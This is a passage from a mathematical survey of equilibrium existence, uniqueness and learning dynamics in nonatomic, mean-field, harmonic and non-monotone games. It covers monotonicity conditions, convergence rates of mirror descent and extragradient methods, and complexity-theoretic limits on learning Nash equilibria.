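$$\Phi(\gamma) = \int c\,d\gamma + \int \mathcal F(y,\nu(y))\,dy + \frac12\iint\phi(y,z)\,d\nu(y)\,d\nu(z),$$

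where $\mathcal F$ is the integral of $f$ in the density. Differentiating the last term gives $\tfrac12\int(\phi(y,z)+\phi(z,y))\,d\nu(z)$, which matches the players' costs if $\phi$ is symmetric. An extra player at $z$ must raise the cost of $y$ by as much as an extra player at $y$ raises the cost of $z$. This is the earlier symmetry test for cross-effects.

The game has a potential if and only if $\phi$ is symmetric up to terms that depend on $y$ alone or $z$ alone. A term in $y$ alone is a fixed cost of that action, and a term in $z$ alone adds the same amount to the cost of every action. If players have only two actions, such terms can account for any asymmetry, so a game of this form without a potential needs at least three actions.

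When $\phi$ is symmetric, minimising $\Phi$ gives an equilibrium, under mild conditions on $c$, $f$ and $\mu$. For asymmetric $\phi$, Blanchet and Carlier combine minimisation with a fixed-point argument. They fix the interaction at its value for some action distribution $\nu$, which leaves a strictly convex problem in the new distribution of actions. Its unique minimiser $G(\nu)$ varies continuously with $\nu$, and Schauder's fixed-point theorem gives a $\nu$ with $G(\nu) = \nu$, which is an equilibrium action distribution. This existence theorem, which Mas-Colell's argument could not prove, covers any continuous $\phi$, as long as $f$ grows like a power of the density and types have a positive density over a connected region.

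### Uniqueness when the crowd's effect is monotone

Call $\mathcal V$ strictly monotone if

$$\int\big(\mathcal V[\nu_1]-\mathcal V[\nu_2]\big)\,d(\nu_1-\nu_2) > 0 \quad\text{whenever } \nu_1\ne\nu_2.$$

Roughly, actions that gain players become more expensive on average. Blanchet and Carlier prove that all equilibria then have the same distribution of actions, by adapting an argument of Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be equilibria, and write the variational inequality for each against the other:

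$$\int(c+\mathcal V[\nu_1])\,d(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)\ge0, \qquad \int(c+\mathcal V[\nu_2])\,d(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\ge0.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $c$ and leaves $\int(\mathcal V[\nu_1]-\mathcal V[\nu_2])\,d(\nu_1-\nu_2)\le0$, so $\nu_1=\nu_2$. This is Rosen's uniqueness argument with distributions in place of action profiles. Two equilibria may still match types to actions differently if more than one matching minimizes the integral of $c$.

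The market with a continuum of producers satisfies the weak monotonicity inequality for every falling demand curve, because the left-hand side is $-(P(Q_1)-P(Q_2))(Q_1-Q_2)$. With only a few firms, curved demand or a price floor at zero can break monotonicity, but neither does so here. If demand is strictly decreasing, the same argument shows that total output is unique, though each producer's share of it may not be.

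Congestion that rises with density is strictly monotone. Interactions between different actions usually aren't monotone on their own, according to Blanchet and Carlier, but congestion can outweigh them. For $\mathcal V[\nu](y) = \nu(y)+\int\phi(y,z)\,\nu(z)\,dz$ they give the sufficient condition

$$\iint\phi(y,z)^2\,dy\,dz<1.$$

### Three actions that chase one another

A small example shows how much this condition can leave out. Let there be three actions, with shares $\nu_1,\nu_2,\nu_3$ of the population, and let

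$$\mathcal V[\nu] = \nu+\theta\,(P-P^\top)\nu, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathcal V_k = \nu_k+\theta\,(\nu_{k+1}-\nu_{k-1}),$$

where $P$ is the cyclic shift, the indices wrap round, and $\theta>0$. Each action costs more when it is crowded or when the next action is popular, and less when the previous one is. The matrix $P-P^\top$ is the one that rotated play in the ring of three firms.

No potential exists, because the sum around the cycle is $\phi(1,2)+\phi(2,3)+\phi(3,1)=3\theta$, while the sum in the opposite direction is $-3\theta$. The harmless terms would add the same amount to both sums, so they cannot remove the difference.

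For two distributions that differ by $\delta$, the monotonicity product is

$$\delta\cdot\delta+\theta\,\delta\cdot(P-P^\top)\delta=\|\delta\|^2,$$

since the antisymmetric part contributes nothing. The example is therefore strictly monotone for every $\theta$. Without types, the only equilibrium has a third of the players on each action. Adding types and any continuous $c(x,y)$ may change the shares, but they remain unique.

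Blanchet and Carlier's condition becomes $6\theta^2<1$, or $\theta<0.41$, when sums replace the integrals. It limits the size of the interaction, but that size need not matter when the interaction only rotates play.

### Best replies need a weak interaction

Players who follow best replies may never reach an equilibrium, even if it is unique. In the three-action example without types, suppose everybody starts at action 1. The costs of the three actions are then $1$, $-\theta$ and $\theta$, so everybody moves to action 2. Best replies then take everybody to action 3 and back to action 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

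Blanchet and Carlier prove convergence for a smoother class of games with $c(x,y)=\tfrac12|x-y|^2$, a convex $\mathcal V[\nu]$ for every $\nu$, and best replies that stay inside $Y$. If the players believe that the distribution of actions is $\nu$, type $x$ chooses the $y$ that solves $y+\nabla\mathcal V[\nu](y)=x$. Let $T\nu$ be the distribution of these replies. The theorem needs bounds that hold for every belief:

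- The curvature of $\mathcal V[\nu]$ is at least $\lambda>0$ in every direction.
- The determinant of $I+\nabla^2\mathcal V[\nu]$ is at most $M$.
- The integral of $|\nabla\mathcal V[\nu_1]-\nabla\mathcal V[\nu_2]|$ over $Y$ is at most $K$ times $W_1(\nu_1,\nu_2)$, the least average distance that players would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Take one type and two beliefs. Because of the curvature, the two replies differ by at most the difference between the two gradients divided by $1+\lambda$. Averaging over types turns this into an integral against the density of replies, which is at most $M$ times the highest density of types, $\|\mu\|_\infty$. Hence

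$$W_1(T\nu_1,T\nu_2)\le\frac{MK\|\mu\|_\infty}{1+\lambda}\;W_1(\nu_1,\nu_2).$$

If the fraction is below 1, best-reply iteration is a contraction, so it converges geometrically from any starting belief to the unique equilibrium. This condition holds for any game in this class whose interaction is weak enough, whether or not the game has a potential.

Contraction and monotonicity are different requirements. Let types be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $\mathcal V[\nu](y)=\tfrac12y^2+\varepsilon\,y\,m$, where $m$ is the mean action. Type $x$'s best reply is $(x-\varepsilon m)/2$, so each round multiplies the mean's deviation from equilibrium by $-\varepsilon/2$, and best replies converge for $|\varepsilon|<2$. The theorem has the stricter condition that $|\varepsilon|$ be less than 1 divided by the length of $Y$. The monotonicity product is $\varepsilon(m_1-m_2)^2$, so the game is monotone exactly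 when $\varepsilon\ge0$.

At $\varepsilon=-1$, players want to imitate the average. The game isn't monotone, but best replies still converge. At $\varepsilon=3$, the game is monotone, but each round of best replies moves the mean to the other side of the equilibrium and 1.5 times as far from it. If the equilibrium is 0.1, a mean of 0.2 is followed by $-0.05$ and then 0.325. Four Cournot firms with linear demand overshoot by the same factor, and the same shorter steps towards the best reply restore convergence here.

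### Regret for a negligible player

With only a few players, regret is an artificial comparison because it leaves out how the others would have reacted to a different action. In a continuum, one player's action doesn't change anything the others respond to, so regret measures what the player actually lost by not choosing the best fixed action.

Ordinary regret also leads to equilibrium more directly here. Let $\gamma_t$ be the joint distribution in round $t$, and let $R$ be the players' average regret after $T$ rounds. Then for every $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$, with action marginal $\nu$,

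$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\int(c+\mathcal V[\nu_t])\,d(\gamma_t-\gamma)\le\frac RT.$$

If $\mathcal V$ is monotone, the earlier argument from linearised regret still applies, so the average joint distribution is a Minty solution up to an error of $R/T$. If the costs also satisfy Mas-Colell's continuity condition and $R/T$ tends to zero, every limit point of the average is an equilibrium. Ordinary regret is enough because the average is over distributions, and the cost is linear in them.

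Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I*, prove this for finitely many actions and any process with vanishing average regret. They also study dual averaging with a learning rate that rescales the whole running total each round. The population's actual state converges to the unique equilibrium of any strictly monotone game if the rates are proportional to $1/n^p$ for $0<p<1$ and the convex function is entropy or squared distance. When the game is only monotone, they prove that the average state converges, with rates of $1/\sqrt n$.

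The three-action example is strictly monotone, so under dual averaging the shares converge to one third each for every $\theta$. Hadikhanloo and colleagues give no rate of convergence to equilibrium, but with finitely many actions the rates for finite-dimensional variational inequalities apply. For example, suppose all players start from the same mixed strategy and use online gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Near the equilibrium of the three-action game, each round multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by $(1-\eta)^2+3\eta^2\theta^2$. At $\theta=2$ the best step size is $\eta=\tfrac1{13}$, and the distance falls by about 4% per round.

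### Continuous actions

With a continuum of actions, the finite-dimensional rates no longer apply. Hadikhanloo (2017), in *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games*, studies players who share a cost function but have different action sets. Mas-Colell's types fit this model if a player of type $x$ chooses among the pairs $(x,y)$ with $x$ held fixed. The players learn by dual averaging with step size $1/n$.

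The distribution of actual play converges to equilibrium if the game is monotone, the cost is convex in the player's own action, and almost every player has exactly one cost-minimizing action against any distribution. The theorem also assumes compact action sets, bounded gradients and some continuity. The example with $\varepsilon=3$ meets these conditions, so gradient learning converges in a game where full best replies diverge.

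The assumption of a single cost-minimizing action replaces the earlier assumption of strict monotonicity. This assumption fails in the three-action example, where all three actions have the same cost at equilibrium. Hadikhanloo proves a similar theorem for fictitious play, in which players best-respond to the average of all past distributions instead of the latest one. Neither theorem gives a convergence rate.

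Hynd (2022), in *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games*, does not require a unique cost-minimizing action, but proves convergence only for time averages. For a population without types and with costs continuous in the action and the distribution, he constructs a continuous-time flow of the whole distribution whose time average converges to an equilibrium whenever the game is monotone. In one zero-sum game, the flow circles the equilibrium, which suggests that one can't expect more than convergence of the average. The flow is better suited to computing an equilibrium than to describing players' behavior, because it moves the entire distribution at once.

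### Mean-field games

Mean-field games add time to the model. Each player moves through a series of states, and the cost in each period depends on how the population is spread over the states. Lasry–Lions monotonicity is the inequality for $\mathcal V$ applied to these distributions, with $\ge0$ in place of $>0$. It means that players on average dislike crowded states.

Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, treat games with finitely many states, actions and periods, in which the crowd affects costs but not movement between states. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

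1. Work out how the population spreads over the states under the current policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state and period.
2. Working backwards from the last period, compute the expected remaining cost of each action in every state.
3. Add these costs to running totals, and convert the totals into a new policy, as in exponential weights.

They prove that the continuous-time version converges to the unique equilibrium under a strict form of monotonicity. The proof tracks a sum of Bregman divergences between the equilibrium policy and the current one, weighted by how often players visit each state in equilibrium. Strict monotonicity makes this sum fall. The theorem gives no rate and does not cover the discrete algorithm they run. In their experiments, on games with up to hundreds of billions of states, that algorithm converged much faster than fictitious play. They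 do have a rate for continuous-time fictitious play, where the most a player could gain by deviating falls like $1/t$ in every monotone game of this kind.

*Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) shows that continuous-time mirror descent has average regret of order $1/t$ in any such game, so low regret again does not require monotonicity. It also shows that when $N$ players use a correlated equilibrium of the mean-field game, each can gain at most order $N^{-1/4}$ by deviating, so halving that bound takes 16 times as many players.

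Later work relaxes strict monotonicity or adds convergence rates. Strict monotonicity excludes even games in which players do not affect one another, since each player may then have several optimal policies. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024) proves that actual play converges without strictness. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game*, let the strength of interaction vary between players, as in a network with a continuum of nodes. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, mirror descent converges at rate $1/T$ when players know the costs and transition probabilities, and at rate $T^{-1/4}$ when they must learn from the costs they incur. These rates apply to monotone games with an added regulariser, which generally changes the equilibrium.

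In November 2026, *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* applied the extragradient idea to continuous-time games under Lasry–Lions monotonicity. The method requires costs that are Lipschitz in the population's distribution. Its intermediate iterates need not satisfy the population's law of motion, so monotonicity must hold on a larger set than the flows that players could produce.

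### Where no learning theorem applies

The clearest gap is the case where local congestion over a continuum of actions is combined with an asymmetric interaction. Blanchet and Carlier prove that an equilibrium exists in this case, and that its distribution of actions is unique if congestion outweighs the interaction. But the convergence theorems for continuous actions assume, as Mas-Colell did, that costs vary continuously with the distribution, and local congestion violates that assumption. Gradient steps can also push many players onto the same action, where the density, and therefore the cost, is undefined.

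Blanchet and Carlier compute Cournot-Nash equilibria in one dimension by repeatedly updating the matching of types to actions or the density of actions. The iterations converge in their simulations, but they don't prove that this always happens. Dividing the actions into finitely many bins restores continuity, so dual averaging converges on each grid if the binned game is strictly monotone. But this alone doesn't give a convergence rate that holds as the bins shrink.

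## Games that are not monotone

Most of the convergence results so far assume monotonicity, or at least an equilibrium that is a Minty solution. Many games have neither. What gradient learning can still achieve in these games depends on how much other structure they have, and harmonic games have a lot.

### Harmonic games

In a harmonic game, where the weighted gains from unilateral deviations cancel, there are a fully mixed equilibrium $x^*$ and positive weights $m_i$, one per player, with

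$$\sum_i m_i\,F_i(x)\cdot(x_i-x_i^*) = 0 \quad\text{for every } x.$$

This is a weighted Minty inequality that holds with equality everywhere. It restricts $F$ only in relation to $x^*$, so the game need not be monotone. One example is the earlier game with costs $z_1z_2z_3$, $z_1z_2z_3$ and $-2z_1z_2z_3$, where $z_i$ is the difference between the probabilities of player $i$'s two options. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when at least two of the players mix evenly, so the equilibria form three lines that cross at $z=0$. This set is not convex, as it would be in a monotone game. The points $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ are equilibria, but their midpoint is not, because player 3 gains there by raising $z_3$.

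Legacci and colleagues proved that dual averaging in continuous time is Poincaré recurrent in every harmonic game, as it is in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Under exponential weights the conserved quantity behind the proof is

$$\prod_i\prod_b x_{i,b}^{\,\mu_i(b)},$$

where $\mu_i(b)$ is the harmonic weight on player $i$'s action $b$. In the three-player game it is proportional to $(1-z_1^2)(1-z_2^2)(1-z_3^2)$, so play that starts away from the centre can never reach it. Each player's regret stays bounded all the while. Legacci and colleagues remark that it is debatable whether such players have learned anything.

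In discrete time plain play does worse. In matching pennies it spirals out to the boundary and then cycles through best responses forever.

If the step sizes are small enough, adding an extrapolation step makes play converge to the set of Nash equilibria from the neutral start that Legacci and colleagues assume, and it keeps every player's regret below a constant. Players can forecast the next gradient as in the optimistic method, as in extragradient, or with any weighted average of the two forecasts, and different players may use different averages.

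Both results follow from a bound on the sum of the players' weighted regrets, measured against $x^*$. Under the extrapolated method, this sum is at most a constant minus a multiple of the total squared movement of play. In a harmonic game the sum is zero, so the total squared movement is finite. Forecast errors are at most a multiple of the movement, and only these errors can make a player's regret grow.

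For matching pennies with stakes of 1 and entropy, the theorem allows steps up to $\tfrac18$ and bounds each player's regret by $16\ln2\approx11$, however long they play. But the permitted step depends on the weights $m_i$ and on how sensitive everyone's costs are, which a player cannot work out from their own costs. Legacci and colleagues leave open whether a method could tune its own steps.

### A linear rate

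Legacci and colleagues conjectured that this convergence is linear. Lazarsfeld and colleagues later proved it for optimistic and extragradient dual averaging, under a regularity condition. Their argument tracks the Fenchel coupling $C_t$ between $x^*$ and the current scores $y_t$. Rescaling player $i$'s coordinates by $\sqrt{m_i}$ removes the weights from the harmonic identity, and continuous play then conserves the coupling exactly. For discrete steps, the definition of the coupling and the identity give

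$$C_{t+1}-C_t=\begin{cases}+D_{h^*}(y_{t+1},y_t) & \text{for a plain step,}\\ -D_{h^*}(y_t,y_{t+1}) & \text{for an implicit step,}\end{cases}$$

where $D_{h^*}$ is the Bregman divergence of $h^*$, the function that appears in the definition of the coupling. A plain step therefore raises this energy by about as much as an implicit step lowers it. Optimistic and extragradient steps imitate the implicit one. With short steps, they lower the energy by between $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac78$ of $\eta^2\|F(x_t)\|^2$, measured in a norm that depends on the curvature of $h^*$ at the current scores.

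It remains to show that $\|F(x_t)\|^2$ in this norm is at least a fixed multiple of the remaining divergence from equilibrium. The energy then falls by a fixed fraction every round, and

$$D_h(x_\infty,x_{t+1})\le 2\kappa\,D_h(x_\infty,x_0)\,e^{-\gamma\eta^2t},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest $m_i$ to the smallest, and $\gamma>0$ depends on the game, the function $h$ and the starting point. The limit $x_\infty$ is the solution of the harmonic identity closest to the start in a weighted divergence, so the theorem also predicts which equilibrium the players reach.

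The proof needs several assumptions:

- $F$ is bounded and Lipschitz, which holds in every finite game.
- The slope of $h$ becomes infinite at the boundary. Entropy and the logarithmic barrier qualify, but squared distance does not.
- $h$ is strongly convex, and the curvature of $h^*$ changes only gradually as the scores move.
- At every equilibrium that play could reach, the Jacobian of the field is nonsingular in the directions that affect play.

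The last condition always holds in polymatrix games, where each player's gradient is linear in the others' strategies. It fails in the three-player game above, whose equilibria form lines, and the limit predicted from the harmonic identity, $z=0$, is also wrong there. An implicit step with squared distance divides $z_1^2-z_2^2$ by $1-\eta^2z_3^2$, so a positive difference never shrinks. Play then settles at some $(a,0,0)$ with $a\ne0$, where player 1 favors one option and the others mix evenly. The same happens with entropy and small steps.

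Lazarsfeld and colleagues also proved the opposite result for plain play in polymatrix harmonic games. For any fixed bound, the divergence of play from a fully mixed equilibrium grows geometrically as long as it stays within that bound.

The guaranteed rate is very slow. The theorem requires steps of at most $1/880$, and shorter ones in most games, so the bound takes at least $774{,}400/\gamma$ rounds to fall by a factor of $e$. These constants come from the proof technique and are a poor guide to how the method performs.

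### When only a Minty solution exists

Suppose now that all we know is that some Minty solution $x^*$ exists. For extragradient with trial profiles $y_t$ and a step $\eta<1/L$, the usual expansion still gives

$$\|x_{t+1}-x^*\|^2\le\|x_t-x^*\|^2-(1-\eta^2L^2)\|x_t-y_t\|^2.$$

The squared moves $\|x_t-y_t\|^2$ have a finite sum, so at least one of the first $T$ moves is of order $1/\sqrt T$ or smaller. The gap at $y_t$ is at most a constant times the move in round $t$, so at least one of the first $T$ rounds has a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ or smaller. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

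In a monotone game the residual never rises, so the bound on the best round also holds for the latest one. Under the Minty condition alone, the bound holds only for the best round, and the players cannot identify that round unless they pool their gradients.

Optimistic play still keeps every player's regret bounded. The sum of the players' linearised regrets is never negative, because it is at least their sum against $x^*$, which is non-negative. The argument for harmonic games therefore applies.

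Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, gave a method whose running time grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains every Minty solution and repeats three steps:

1. Test the centre $a$. If its gap is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
2. Otherwise take a gradient step from $a$ to $\tilde a=\Pi_X\big(a-\tfrac1{2L}F(a)\big)$.
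3. Use $F(\tilde a)$ to cut away half of the ellipsoid, and enclose the remaining half in a smaller one.

(If the centre lies outside the feasible set, any plane that separates it from the set serves as the cut.) The trial step is essential. The Minty solutions may be a single point, and an ordinary cut along $F(a)$ could pass right through it, so that the ellipsoid could keep shrinking without the method ever finding an approximate equilibrium. With the trial step, every Minty solution $x^*$ satisfies

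$$F(\tilde a)\cdot(a-x^*)\ge F(\tilde a)\cdot(a-\tilde a)\ge L\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2,$$

and $\|a-\tilde a\|$ is at least a constant times $\varepsilon$ when $a$ fails the test. Each cut therefore clears the Minty solutions by a margin of order $\varepsilon^2$, and the volume of the ellipsoid cannot fall below a known level unless the method has already stopped. In $d$ dimensions, a tenfold smaller $\varepsilon$ adds about $23d^2$ rounds to the bound, whereas it multiplies the extragradient bound by 100.

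This method computes an equilibrium, but players in a repeated game could not use it as a learning rule. Each cut combines all the players' gradients, so someone must collect them and announce the next centre. The centres may lie far apart, and some may be infeasible. There is no bound on what a player loses by playing them, and no guarantee about what happens if one player stops following instructions.

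Anagnostides and colleagues apply the method to harmonic games and obtain the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate equilibria in those with many players and a compact description. The weights $m_i$ are unknown in these games, so the algorithm searches for them along with the strategies.

A linear program can determine whether a finite game has a Minty solution if the game's payoffs are listed in full. For games with a compact description, the problem is coNP-complete, even when every player has just two actions.

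When a game has no Minty solution, there is a short proof of this. If $x^*$ is a Minty solution, then $F(x)\cdot(x^*-x)\le0$ at every $x$, so the average of this product over any distribution of profiles is also at most zero. A distribution that makes the average of $F(x)\cdot(u-x)$ positive for every $u$ therefore proves that no Minty solution exists. For example, when both players have cost $-x_1x_2$, the distribution that puts half its weight on $(1,1)$ and half on $(-1,-1)$ gives an average of 2 for every $u$. An extended version of the algorithm always returns either an approximate equilibrium or such a distribution in polynomial time, although each of these tasks is intractable by itself in the worst case.

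### Weaker structure

The weak Minty condition, which Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan proposed in 2021 for problems without constraints, lets the field push play away from $x^*$ as long as the field is strong there:

$$F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)\ge-\rho\,\|F(x)\|^2.$$

An implicit step changes the squared distance to $x^*$ by at most $-\eta(\eta-2\rho)\|F(x_{t+1})\|^2$, so it is guaranteed to reduce this distance only if $\eta>2\rho$. Extragradient and optimistic steps approximate the implicit step only while $\eta$ is small compared with $1/L$, so $\rho$ must be a small fraction of $1/L$. For example, suppose three players in a ring have costs $x_i(2.1\,x_{i+1}-1.9\,x_{i-1})$ and unconstrained actions. The field mostly rotates play about the equilibrium at 0 but also pushes it slightly outwards when the actions sum to zero, and $\rho\approx0.0083$. From such profiles, extragradient with $\eta=0.1$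 multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 0.96 a round, while $\eta=0.01$ increases it by 0.04% a round, so shortening the steps, the usual remedy for unstable play, makes things worse here. For constrained problems, Anagnostides and colleagues replace $\|F(x)\|^2$ by the squared gap at $x$. Their algorithm still works if $\rho\le1/(72R^2L)$, where $R$ is the radius of a ball that contains the feasible set.

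Hidden monotonicity is a different kind of structure. The game looks irregular in the variables that the players control, but it is monotone in quantities that those variables determine. Suppose player $i$ sets a dial $\theta_i$, the dial fixes $x_i=\tanh\theta_i$, and the costs are $\tfrac12x_1^2+x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12x_2^2-x_1x_2$. The game is strongly monotone in $x$, but the costs are not convex in the dials. If the players follow the gradients in $\theta$ in continuous time, the chain rule gives $\dot x_i=-s_i(x_i)^2F_i(x)$, where $s_i(x_i)=1-x_i^2$ is the slope of the dial and $F$ is the gradient field in $x$. The function

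$$V(x)=\sum_i\int_{x_i^*}^{x_i}\frac{u-x_i^*}{s_i(u)^2}\,du$$

then changes at the rate $-F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)$, because the slopes cancel, so play converges to the equilibrium $x^*=(0,0)$. It may take a long time, since a player whose dial is far from zero sees almost no gradient. The cancellation also relies on each dial moving a single number. If several dials jointly set several quantities, plain gradient steps can distort the field in ways that no such sum corrects, and a player would have to know the map from dials to quantities to undo the distortion.

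### Why no rule works in every game

All these results apply to a particular class of games. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published the oldest theorem against a universal learning rule. They proved that no uncoupled rule converges in every finite game with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoffs. In the theorem, time is continuous, and each player's velocity is a smooth function of the current mixed profile and that player's own payoff function, with no memory or randomness. Convergence means that play rests at the equilibrium and approaches it, with a linearised motion that pulls inwards.

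In matching pennies, for example, player 1's equilibrium probability $x_1$ depends only on player 2's payoffs. A small change in those payoffs moves the equilibrium to a nearby value of $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ the same. The change does not affect player 1's rule, yet player 1 must also be at rest at the new equilibrium. Player 1's velocity is therefore zero at all these nearby values of $x_1$, so its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero. By the same argument, the derivative of player 2's velocity with respect to $x_2$ is zero. The Jacobian of the motion then has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot both have negative real parts.

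This argument does not apply to a learner that uses memory. The optimistic method is uncoupled but uses the last two gradients, and it converges in matching pennies. Memory of this kind has not produced a rule that works in every game, but randomness has achieved more. According to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), Hart and Mas-Colell themselves described an uncoupled random rule in 2006 that converges almost surely to approximate equilibria.

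Milionis and colleagues drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled. They show that even if every player knows all the payoffs, there are games in which no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every start. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed profiles. The loop can be shrunk continuously to a point within that space, but not while staying near its original position. If a rule brought play from every start to the loop and kept it close afterwards, then following the rule for long enough from every point the loop passes through as it shrinks would give a way to shrink it while staying nearby, which is impossible.

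Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain that this theorem relies on strong assumptions. Its example is degenerate, since almost every game has only finitely many equilibria. The theorem also uses a demanding notion of convergence, in which every equilibrium is a resting point and some function falls steadily along play and takes the same value at all connected equilibria. Without that last requirement, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game.

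A second theorem by Milionis and colleagues does not depend on degeneracy. For a set of games with positive measure, no rule of this type converges to the set of $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibria, with $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The trivial rule does not contradict this theorem, because the rule leads to one exact equilibrium, while the theorem concerns convergence to the whole set of approximate equilibria.

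The trivial rule is not a model of learning, because the players must know the equilibrium before they take the first step. Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise by showing that one can decide in polynomial time whether a two-player game has an equilibrium on a given line, and find it if so. A single step of the trivial rule gives the direction of the equilibrium, so anyone who could compute that step could then find the equilibrium on the line in that direction. Computing the step is therefore as hard as computing the equilibrium.

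They conjecture more generally that if each step of a rule takes polynomial time and the rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have solutions, and computing a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in the class. The conjecture is difficult to prove because it also covers rules that need exponentially many steps, which would not yield a fast algorithm. Biggar and colleagues give evidence that the standard style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, will not settle the conjecture.

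They do prove a weaker version, which assumes that the rule also comes with a function that is easy to compute and falls at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If such a rule existed, PPAD would equal CLS, a smaller class of problems that continuous local search can solve. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal. In games that have a potential, the potential is such a function, and this result suggests that anyone is unlikely to find a workable substitute that covers all games.

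Computational hardness limits how quickly play can approach equilibrium, even without any conjecture about single steps. If every round took polynomial time and play came close to equilibrium within polynomially many rounds, one could compute an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time by simulating the players. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2015 that computing an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when $F$ is linear and the permitted error is a fixed constant. Soleymani and colleagues note that a central planner who knows every payoff faces the same obstacle, so neither memory nor communication removes it, and randomness is not known to help. A learner who wants a guarantee has to accept exponentially long play, restrict the class of games, or aim for something weaker than Nash equilibrium.

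### Distributions in place of equilibria

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, choose a weaker target. They look for a distribution of profiles that satisfies the variational inequality on average:

$$\mathbb E_x\,F(x)\cdot(\phi(x)-x)\ge-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\phi\in\Phi,$$

where $\Phi$ is a chosen set of maps from $X$ to itself. An equilibrium played with certainty always satisfies this. The larger $\Phi$ is, the fewer distributions qualify.

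If $\Phi$ contains only constant maps, the left-hand side compares play with one fixed profile, and the empirical distribution of play solves the problem with an error equal to the players' summed linearised regret divided by $T$. Online gradient descent therefore finds an approximate solution in any game with bounded gradients, monotone or not. This version is close to coarse correlated equilibrium but weaker, because it sums the players' gains from deviating, so one player's loss can offset another's gain. In the zero-sum game with costs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$, the distribution split evenly between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ is an exact solution, although player 1 could reduce their cost by 1 per round by always playing 0. Maps that change only one player's action prevent this offsetting and give coarse correlated equilibrium. Maps that let a player respond to their own recommendation give correlated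 equilibrium.

The definition also makes sense outside ordinary games, because the feasible set can include shared constraints and the field need not be continuous. For example, the variational inequality has no solution for the earlier field on $[-1,1]$ that equals $-1$ for $x\le0$ and $1$ for $x>0$. However, the distribution that puts probability $1/2$ on each of $-\delta$ and $\delta$ solves the expected version with constant maps to within $\delta$.

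Tractability depends on $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ contains all linear maps from $X$ to itself, an ellipsoid method finds a solution in time polynomial in the dimension and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. When linear inequalities describe $X$, a learning rule can also find one by solving one quadratic program per round, over a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. If $\Phi$ contains every measurable map, the condition implies that the average gap over the distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Some profile in the distribution must then be an approximate equilibrium, so the problem is PPAD-hard again. Including a single quadratic map in $\Phi$ is enough to make the problem hard.

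The linear version is stricter than correlated equilibrium, because a linear map can make one player's new action depend on what the others were about to do. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as letting a player see a fresh random draw from another player's recommended strategy before deciding. They find that the linear version excludes some correlated equilibria in a game where two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

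The main objection is that a solution may be far from any equilibrium. Averaging the solution helps if $F(x)\cdot(u-x)$ is concave in $x$ for every $u$, as in zero-sum polymatrix games. The mean of a solution with constant maps then solves the ordinary variational inequality to the same accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues show by example that the existence of a Minty solution does not guarantee this.

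Without such structure, solutions can be very poor. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's example, both players use dominated actions in every round and have no regret. The distribution of play solves the version with constant maps, but none of its profiles is an equilibrium, and neither is their mean. The version with linear maps excludes this example, because a linear map can replace each dominated action with the action that dominates it. Linear maps cannot exclude all such cases unless P = PPAD. The ellipsoid method returns a distribution over polynomially many profiles, and computing the gap of each takes polynomial time. If one of those profiles were always an approximate equilibrium, checking them all would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time.
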